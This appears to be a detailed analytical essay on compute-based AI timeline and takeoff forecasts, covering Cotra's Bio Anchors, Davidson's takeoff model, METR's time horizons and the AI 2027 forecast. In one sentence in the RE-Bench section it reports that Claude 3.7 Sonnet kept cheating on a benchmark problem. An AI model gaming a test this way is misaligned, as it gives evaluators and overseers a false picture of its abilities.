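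Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the framework treats the development of AGI as a sequence of separate trials, each of which succeeds or fails. Some critics reject this set-up entirely. A reader of the LessWrong version thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the prior useless. Davidson agrees that research doesn't consist of independent trials, but argues that his results depend on his inputs and hardly at all on this assumption. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of his original ones. He admits that other models might differ more.

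A more practical limitation is that the forecast leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson did this on purpose, to get a starting point that one could then update on further evidence, but the results are odd if one forgets to update. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the version that uses calendar years and p = 1/300 will count 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036, and the chance of AGI by then will have fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. Over the same period, AI went from failing at most programming tasks to completing ones that take a skilled person many hours. Counting researchers or computing power instead of years accounts for the extra investment in AI, but still not for its results. Davidson's later takeoff model does account for AI's growing abilities, by relating the computing power used to train a system to the share of human work it can do.

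## Compute-based forecasts: brains, language models and wartime industry

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built his takeoff model on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (usually called Bio Anchors), asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To find the date, she estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, and how fast developers would gain computation and learn to use it more efficiently. She counted computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, a one followed by 23 zeros.

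### Six ways to measure a brain

Nobody could directly measure how much computation a machine would need for general intelligence, so Cotra estimated it from the brain. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, she took the brain as a "proof of concept". A certain amount of computation had already produced a general intelligence, so that amount should be some guide to what a machine would need. One reason to count computation rather than good ideas is that many of the designs behind deep learning had been around for decades but became competitive only once researchers had more computation to run them.

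This argument works well for showing that some finite amount of computation is enough, but much less well for estimating how much, because machines may learn more or less efficiently than animals and it isn't clear what counts as training a brain. One could count a single childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra worked through six answers, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
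|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 15–20% |
| Genome | A model as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
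| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 1e38 | 15–20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Versions of the figures differ on whether the short or the long horizon gets 20%, but the three neural network anchors total 65% in each.

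The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, which fire between once every ten seconds and twice a second, and Cotra's central estimate puts this at 1e15 FLOP per second. People take about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so the total is 1e24 FLOP. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind had already used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure to 1e27 to allow for the state of machine learning in 2020, and then to 1e28 because nobody had built such a system yet, which made very low requirements look implausible.

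To make such allowances, Cotra had to judge how far engineers lag behind nature. She put machine learning about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Learning algorithms changed enormously over that time, so the comparisons were not a measure of the algorithms.

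The neural network anchors matter most. They start from a model that performs 1e16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. Judging by existing networks, a model that fast would have about 3e14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

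Cotra estimates from machine learning that a model needs roughly 1,700 × parameters^0.8 data points, which is 6.5e14 for 3e14 parameters. If each data point takes the model nine hours, the total is 1e16 FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × 6.5e14, or about 2e35 FLOP. Cotra put a probability distribution on each input and got a median of 3e34. Only the first factor, 1e16, comes from biology. The anchors with most of the weight take the size of the model from the brain, and how much training it needs from language models and game-playing programs.

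Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that has to learn a new profession. Cotra thought a transformative model would need to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so a horizon of years was a natural starting point. But she also thought the horizon could be shorter, because human trainers can reward a good early move without waiting for the outcome, and a long chain of reasoning consists of short steps that a model could learn separately. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. It accounts for the entire difference between the short and long anchors, which is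 seven orders of magnitude.

She could test one anchor, the genome anchor, which assumes that training only has to find as much information as the genome holds, about 750 megabytes. She calculated that, if this were true, training a model no bigger than a mouse's brain to learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost only about $2 million, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network of that size. She doubted the anchor because researchers had tried to build systems that learn this quickly and had little success, which is hard to explain if training one costs only $2 million.

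### From the anchors to a date

To forecast the speed of progress, Cotra extended three trends. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

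Together these gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

Because computation grows exponentially, the choice of anchor affects the forecast date less than the gap of thirteen orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors might suggest. Davidson lists the dates that Bio Anchors implies for three requirements: 2043 for 1e33 FLOP, 2050 for 1e36 and 2062 for 1e39. A requirement a million times larger therefore delays the date by 19 years. That is still a long time for anyone making plans, but an error in the assumed growth rate can easily shift the date by as much. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed substantially from Cotra on the inputs that determine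 this rate, which are hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. They were not asked about the training requirement, so their forecasts provide no evidence about the comparison with the brain.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson kept Cotra's endpoint, with his own median at 1e36 FLOP, and asked how long the final stage before it would take. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year if it prioritised them. World output is about $100 trillion a year and half of it pays for labour, so AI at the starting point could add a fifth of that half, or about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes,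 such as self-driving cars, could get AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do everything than AI that can do a fifth of everything. If the first needs 1e36 FLOP and the second needs 1e32, the gap is four orders of magnitude. Neither system existed when Davidson was writing, so he had to estimate the gap from other things that vary with size.

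One of these is the human brain. Data on brain size and test scores suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 steps of 10%, which would add some 120 points. Davidson thinks that would be enough to go from performing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to performing all of them, though he calls this "extrapolating heroically". A model ten times as large would normally also train on ten times as much data, so the gap in training computation between these two levels would be a hundredfold. If the learning time stays the same, as it roughly does for people with larger brains, the gap is only tenfold.

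Evidence from language models suggests a larger gap. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and anyone who tried both could see the improvement. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which would require 90,000 times (300 × 300) as much computation, or about five orders of magnitude. He also looked at tests of language ability, where the trend suggested that some tests would take 10,000 times as much computation to solve as others. The economy includes a wider variety of tasks than these tests do, so the true gap should be larger than four orders of magnitude.

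A third estimate uses Cotra's horizons. If models trained on ten-second tasks can do a fifth of the work, but the rest requires training on month-long tasks, the difference in horizon alone accounts for more than five orders of magnitude. But the gap may be smaller. Companies find it hard to automate part of a job because they have to reorganise the rest, so AI that can profitably do a fifth of all tasks may already be close to doing them all. Davidson shortens the gap for this reason but doesn't quantify the effect. The gap is at most about nine orders of magnitude, because he thought the best AI of the time would still not reach 20% if scaled up 300-fold to 1e27 effective FLOP, and 1e36 is nine orders of magnitude above that.

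His best guess is four, with anything from one to eight possible. He thinks less than two would be out of line with language models, and much more than five would be out of line with brains. The table shows how long each gap takes to cross in his toy model, where people do all the research without help from AI. He gives the times for two and four, and the others follow from the same rates.

| Basis for the gap | Orders of magnitude | Time to cross without AI's help |
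|---|---|---|
| Low end of Davidson's range | 1 | 1–2 years |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 | 2–3 years |
| Davidson's best guess | 4 | About 8 years |
| Growth of language models | 5 | About 10 years |
| Training on long tasks | More than 5 | More than 10 years |
| High end of Davidson's range | 8 | About 17 years |

Someone who trusts the brain evidence therefore gets a takeoff about a quarter as long as someone who trusts the language models.

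In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers argues that he shouldn't have compromised between the two. The reviewer says the relevant gap is between the easiest and the hardest useful task for a machine. IQ measures people on one scale, and those who score higher tend to be better at everything. Machines are superhuman at some things and useless at others, so the gap for them should be wider than IQ suggests. That makes the brain figure a minimum. When several pieces of evidence each give a minimum, the estimate should be at least the largest of them, so an average is too low. The reviewer also saw no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data. Without that assumption, the brain figure falls from two orders of magnitude to one.

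This objection is persuasive. If it is right, the gap is at least the roughly four orders of magnitude estimated from the language tests, and probably more. The toy model's takeoff would then last longer than eight years. The reviewer also suggested that tasks AI has to learn by trial and error might add another four orders of magnitude. But the largest minimum is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and the language-test estimate rests on "two more jumps like GPT-2 to GPT-3", which is one person's impression of two language models.

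### Munitions and space research

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so Davidson could forecast each rate separately and take the sum. All three grow faster after what he calls "wake up", when governments and investors realise how much AI might be worth. He assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. It hadn't happened when he wrote, so he needed past cases of an industry that suddenly faced enormous demand.

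He looked at wartime munitions production, the recent growth of chip sales and the time it takes to build a chip factory, and guessed that world spending on AI computation would double about every three years. His estimate for research on better chips drew on the growth of American defence and space research spending after the Second World War, and on research spending in other fields. He settled on growth of 17% a year, a doubling every four years, and says he chose this figure by eye.

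These are the rates he arrived at:

| Source of growth | Doubling time after "wake up" | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computation | 3 years | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 |
| Algorithms | 2.2 years | 0.14 |

The sum is about a third of an order of magnitude a year at first. Chips then improve faster, and Davidson uses 0.4. A company can also temporarily raise the total to about 0.7 by devoting a growing share of the world's chips to a single training run, until that share reaches a limit. In the toy model, the boost covers one order of magnitude of the gap, and the remaining three take 3 / 0.4, or seven and a half years.

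The munitions comparison has a moderate effect on the result. If spending on chips doubled every year and a half instead of every three years, the speed would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and those three orders of magnitude would take six years. The comparison with defence and space research has much less effect, at least in a short takeoff. In Davidson's model, progress depends on all the research money ever spent, and a sudden increase in annual spending changes that total slowly. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year, which is long after his median takeoff has ended.

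In both cases, a government had decided to pay and the industry did expand. The cases are reasonable evidence of how fast production can grow once it is funded, but they are little evidence of whether private investors will fund it. Davidson describes his own treatment of investment as "hacky". A chip factory may also be much harder to duplicate than a factory making shells.

### When AI does part of the research

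The Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed, runs in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses that to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. AI then does that share of the work in the economy, in chip design and in research on algorithms. The extra work speeds up growth in all three areas, so the next training run is larger than it would otherwise have been.

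How much AI helps depends on how badly the remaining human work holds things up. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half and get twice as much of it done, and if AI keeps pace, total output doubles. Companies can also run far more AIs than there are people, but a surplus on one half of the tasks only partly makes up for a shortage on the other. Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AI would raise output by only another factor of four, so automating half the tasks multiplies it by between two and eight. More generally, if AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

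1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

or 1.25 to 2 for a fifth of the tasks and 4 to 64 for three quarters. The exponent of 3 stands for an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence for it.

The full model also includes things that neither people nor AIs can replace, such as machines in factories and computers for experiments on algorithms. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra equipment would multiply the economy's output by six and progress on chips by a hundred. But he also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI may already be doing, say, 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of all tasks.

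| Version of the forecast | Length of takeoff, years | 10th to 90th percentile | Everything automatable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gap of 4, no AI help | 8 | – | – |
| Full model, gap of 4, no AI help | 12 | – | – |
| Full model, best guesses | 5 | – | 2044 |
| 10,000 random draws of the inputs | 2.9 | 0.8 to 12.5 | 2043 |
| The same, with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6.1 | 2033 |
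| Davidson's own view | 3 | 0.3 to 20 | – |

Without AI's help, the full model takes 12 years, longer than the toy model because it includes more bottlenecks. AI's help cuts this to five. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random, lowers it to about three, partly because Davidson threw out draws in which the AI of the time could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. Draws that combined a very wide gap with a low training requirement failed this check, so it removed many wide gaps and the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3. His own view has the same median but a wider spread, since he added some probability of a sudden jump in ability and allowed for delays in putting new systems to work.

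The 1e31 row shows how much the forecast still depends on estimates based on the brain. Davidson took the training requirement mainly from Bio Anchors, and in his analysis it affected the length of takeoff more than any other input, including the gap itself. Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings full automation ten years earlier and also makes takeoff 40% shorter. Takeoff shortens for two reasons. The gap can't be wider than the distance between today's AI and the requirement for full automation, so a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. And if AI can automate 20% of tasks while training runs still use a tiny share of the world's chips, a company can cross much of the gap just by buying more chips.

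If the requirement for full automation stays at 1e36, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation earlier, because AI reaches 20% of tasks sooner and so starts helping sooner. The brain evidence for a narrow gap therefore implies a later date for full automation as well as a faster takeoff, which is easy to forget when people call an input "aggressive".

### What events have overtaken

In February 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared both forecasts with what had happened since. It used a check of Davidson's model that John Crox had published in 2025 with data from Epoch AI.

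| Input | Cotra and Davidson | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training, and the price of computation | – | Close to what both expected |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Developers trained for longer, which added to growth |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 30% better each year | About 200% better each year |
| Effective compute, all together | 3.6 times as much each year | 10.7 times as much each year |

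Getting the spending roughly right was a considerable achievement in 2020, when the data centres of the past few years would have seemed extravagant. The mistake was in the algorithms. Some arithmetic shows how much it cost. Early in the decade the finish line was about twelve orders of magnitude away. At 3.6 times a year that takes 22 years, and at 10.7 times it takes 12, so the date moves from the early 2040s to the early 2030s even if AI never helps with the research. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference in growth. (Cotra's published median was later than the early 2040s because her trends slow down and some of her anchors are very high.)

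Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition on ImageNet, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow test that many researchers could aim at directly. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she wrote that of the four main parts of her model, this estimate was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". Davidson saw measurements from various fields that showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but like Cotra, he was cautious and assumed two and a half. He warned that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

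Cotra's adjustment accounted for the smaller part of the error. Halving every 16 months means an improvement of about 68% a year. If she had used that figure unadjusted, her estimate would still have been far below 200%, and about 70% of the error on a logarithmic scale would have remained. Most of the error came from using image recognition as a guide. The study's target, a 2012 result, had become easy to reach, and the retrospective cites later research in which the measured speed of progress varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

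One of the reviewers had offered a possible explanation in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, which compares two designs for language models, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, and the reviewer estimates that it is about 150 times larger at 1e36 FLOP than at 1e24. Davidson's model multiplies computation by a fixed efficiency factor, so it doesn't include this growth. If two or three more such changes occurred, measurements on small models would understate progress by a factor of thousands or millions.

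Other critics had questioned roughly the right parts of Cotra's model. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that, though elaborate, it depended on one or two inputs. He meant mainly the falling price of chips, but mentioned in passing that her forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. He also noticed that she had used fixed numbers for the trends in algorithms and prices but a wide distribution for the training requirement, so all her uncertainty was about the brain. That helps to explain why her forecast put less than a 10% chance on dates that many forecasters now treat as central.

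Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that no efficiency factor could represent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that they had not found one as of February 2026. But it agrees with his other argument, that 2050 was too late because either deep learning would succeed sooner or people would find something better before then. Kannegieter, by contrast, gave Davidson five separate arguments for later dates.

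Davidson did foresee that models could make up for less training by using more computation on each answer, though he left this out of his main results. OpenAI had found that letting a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that longer thinking might reduce the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, and including this effect brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. The reviewer urged him to include it in the main results. Since 2024 AI companies have built their reasoning models around this approach.

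The retrospective is less convincing when it argues that the anchors hardly mattered because the high and low ones cancelled out and the most plausible one was near the average. That is true of Cotra's weights, but estimates based only on the short-horizon anchor would have differed by seven orders of magnitude from estimates based only on the long one. That gap amounts to nearly 13 years at the speed Cotra and Davidson expected, and nearly seven at the actual speed.

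It also rules out the short horizon on the grounds that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR's time horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is how long a model must act during training before it gets useful feedback. A model could learn from short exercises and then complete long tasks, a possibility Cotra listed, so METR's measurements can't show which of her anchors was right.

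Crox got a date of 2030 from Davidson's model by putting in the actual trends and lowering the training requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* mentions only the trends, and takes the result as a sign that the method was sound. The trends alone moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. When Crox also lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, the central date became late 2028, and the average over his scenarios was 2030. To set the lower requirement, he estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's gap to work out how much further there was to go. The 2.5% was a judgement, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

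So the model that now gives 2030 bases its finish line on language models instead of the brain. This may well be an improvement, since forecasters can now observe language models at work, which they could barely do in 2020. But it means the new date isn't evidence for the old anchors. Nor has any event confirmed the date, since events so far have tested only the forecasting models' inputs. The retrospective compares 2030 with what other forecasters currently believe, and some of them, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, give much later dates.

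Takeoff forecasts are even further from being tested, although the faster trends affect them too. At 10.7 times a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes just under four years to cross without any help from AI, half as long as in Davidson's toy model. That holds only if spending keeps growing at the recent rate, and Davidson expected it to slow once companies could no longer raise the share of the world's chips that they use for training. Nobody has yet measured the gap itself, which would require establishing what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate at several levels of effective compute. Forecasters have mostly turned to a quantity that is easier to observe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors used a simplified version of Davidson's model in a practice scenario that they later scrapped, but they based AI 2027's timeline on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

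## The AI 2027 timeline: the length of coding tasks

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company builds a superhuman coder in 2027 and uses it to speed up its own research. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, explains the calculation behind the date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own numbers into one of the paper's two models.

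AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does. The company must be able to run thirty times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. People still decide what to research. AI 2027 dates this milestone using the trend in METR's time horizon, so the past cases it reasons from are AI results on a set of tests, mostly in software.

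### What METR measures

METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

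The curve has a simple form. If a task has to double in length n times to reach the AI's 50% horizon, then

odds of success = e^(β × n)

For a task as long as the horizon, n is 0 and the odds are even. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts β at about 0.6 for METR's own tasks, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. An 80% success rate, or odds of 4 to 1, takes about 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. An AI that completes ten-hour tasks 50% of the time should complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time. On the same curve, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

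A single horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish them several times faster.

The people METR hires have never seen the code before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would need less time. Lifland cites a comparison on METR's own code in which hired testers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as people who knew it.

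METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks and remeasured recent models. When METR (2026) combined the new results with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time was still about seven months (196 days). METR fits an exponential trend because a straight line and a hyperbola both fit the data worse in March 2025. It also rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

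### Why the forecasters chose it

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* concedes that length is an odd measure of intelligence. Teenagers write fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play, and a poor programmer can't write short programs well either. But AI fails differently from people. In METR's tests, people usually did better on a hard task when they had more time, whereas an AI stopped improving on a task beyond its horizon.

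The group attributes this to training. AI companies train their models mostly on tasks that they can grade quickly and cheaply, such as predicting the next word or solving small coding problems. They can't have an AI practise founding a company a billion times. People have years of experience with long projects, and whatever evolution has given them. The group uses Cotra's effective horizon length to explain why long tasks are hard for AI. Cotra had used it to estimate how much compute training would take.

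If this explanation is right, a longer time horizon means that AI is getting better at planning and at correcting its own mistakes, skills that research engineers need constantly. The group wasn't bothered that the trend might hold only for coding, since they wanted a date for superhuman coders. Coding tests resemble the work those coders would do more closely than brains or wartime munitions do.

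METR had already made the simplest forecast of this kind. It estimated when AI would be able to do coding tasks that take one working month, or about 167 hours, a length chosen partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. AI would reach that length in 2030 if the trend since 2019 continued, and in 2027 if the faster trend since 2024 did. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would reach a more demanding milestone, and they used ranges instead of single numbers.

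### Extending the trend

The simpler of their two methods divides a distance by a speed and then makes some adjustments. These are the April 2025 inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon needed | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
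| Chance that doublings get shorter / stay the same / get longer | 40% / 50% / 10% | 45% / 45% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

All task lengths are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between seven months for METR's long trend, 3.5 months for the trend since 2024, and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding tasks.

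The forecasters disagree most about how long a task an AI must be able to complete. Lifland thinks it would have to complete real projects that take the best engineers six months. He raises this to ten years on METR's tests because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and because METR's hired testers are slower than a top company's staff. His range extends to 1,200 years to allow for how much the tests may differ from the job, not because he expects anyone to need an AI that can carry out a 1,200-year project.

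Jurkovic bases his lower figure on the hired testers in METR's data, whose own time horizon is only about 90 minutes when they are scored in the same way as the AIs. An AI might therefore outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon passes 90 minutes. The AI Futures Project explains the testers' short horizon differently, saying that people gave up because they didn't want to spend months on practice tasks for limited pay. This seems more likely, and it weakens the case for the low end of Jurkovic's range. It doesn't affect his other argument, that an AI with a one-month horizon could do much of AI R&D with a little help from people.

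The two ends of Lifland's range put the date only a little over five years apart if each doubling takes 4.5 months. Twelve hundred years is 14,400 times as long as one month, which is about 14 doublings.

The forecast date also depends on the shape of the trend. To model accelerating growth, the forecasters made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend reaches Lifland's central finish line in 73 months, in April 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, it gets there in 37 months, in April 2028. Both versions of the model also include a speedup in research as AI improves, which brings the dates forward. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

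The following illustration uses a more recent starting point. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Suppose the finish lines are still those of 2025, 250 working hours for Jurkovic and 20,000 for Lifland. The distances are then 6.3 and 12.7 doublings. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

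t × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months. With t = 4 and d = 0.9, this gives the first row of the table. The other rows assume a constant doubling time, and all of them leave out AI's help with the research and the adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models.

| Doubling time | To 250 hours (Jurkovic) | To 20,000 hours (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 19 months: December 2027 | 29 months: October 2028 |
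| 4 months | 25 months: June 2028 | 51 months: August 2030 |
| 7 months | 44 months: January 2030 | 89 months: October 2033 |

The dates differ by up to six years, although every row starts from the same measurement. Choosing Lifland's finish line over Jurkovic's adds more than two years if the doubling time stays at four months, but only ten months if it shrinks. The choice of finish line therefore matters less to someone who is confident that progress will accelerate.

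### Starting from research-engineering tests

Lifland preferred the other method, benchmarks and gaps, because it is meant to spell out what coding tests leave out. It starts with RE-Bench, METR's collection of research-engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. An AI or a person can keep improving a solution and check its score along the way. In METR's trials, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

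Lifland and Jurkovic used five of RE-Bench's seven problems. They dropped one because AI could do well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. They counted the benchmark as saturated, or essentially solved, at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when allowed several attempts at each problem. An S-shaped curve through the record scores, with an assumed ceiling of around 2, reached 1.5 in 2026.

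For the simulation, each forecaster chose a range of dates by judgement, using that curve only as a guide. Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026.

The forecasters then estimated how much more progress it would take to get from an AI that has solved RE-Bench to a superhuman coder. They divided this progress into seven gaps and estimated the size of each in months of progress at 2024's speed. Their median estimates follow.

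| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 32.6 | 42.5 | 74.6 |

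The median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland and FutureSearch agreed on when AI would solve RE-Bench, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from their estimates for the gaps. FutureSearch expected AI to get through the first gap, which METR's trend measures most directly, faster than Lifland did. But its medians for the other six gaps add up to 62 months, and Lifland's add up to 24.5. Sums of medians don't convert directly into dates, because the ranges are lopsided and the model has research speeding up as AI improves.

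The three forecasters used the same structure and much the same data, but their medians were five years apart. When they allowed for events outside the model, they gave 2028, 2030 and 2033. Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder was more likely than not by the end of 2027. The date in AI 2027 was originally the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. He later moved his median to 2028, but the group kept 2027, partly to avoid rewriting the scenario and partly because it was still roughly the most likely single year.

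Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch says the biggest disagreement was over work without feedback. Companies train AI with unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) or with ratings from people, and many real projects offer neither until late. If a project takes people six months, he argues, they would need about that long to produce examples of it or to check an AI's attempts, so building an AI that can do it is unlikely to take much less than six months. RE-Bench may overstate AI's ability to do such work. FutureSearch notes that AI agents checked their scores about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times.

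Jurkovic looked for evidence on the same gap in METR's division of its tasks into cleaner and messier ones. On messy tasks under an hour, AI's best success rate in February 2025 was about 60%, a rate it had passed on clean ones 15 months earlier, in November 2023. On longer messy tasks, the best success rate was only about 10%, and the lag was seven months. He still chose a median gap of three months, because he expected an AI that could already handle very long projects to have learned much of what messy tasks require. That may be right, but his estimate is less than half the seven-month lag. FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months is slightly above the 15-month lag.

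The estimate for speed and cost depends on which price trend is extrapolated. Lifland drew on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance was falling about fiftyfold a year, mostly on tests that don't involve long tasks, and on a much faster fall on RE-Bench. FutureSearch expected about tenfold a year. A thirtyfold reduction takes about 10 months at Epoch AI's rate and 18 at FutureSearch's. In December 2025 Lifland corrected a mistake in his reasoning and got about nine months from the RE-Bench data and 22 months from Epoch AI's, up from the 6.9 months he had originally used.

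### Errors and revisions

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both methods. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disputes most of it but accepts several corrections, for which the group paid $500.

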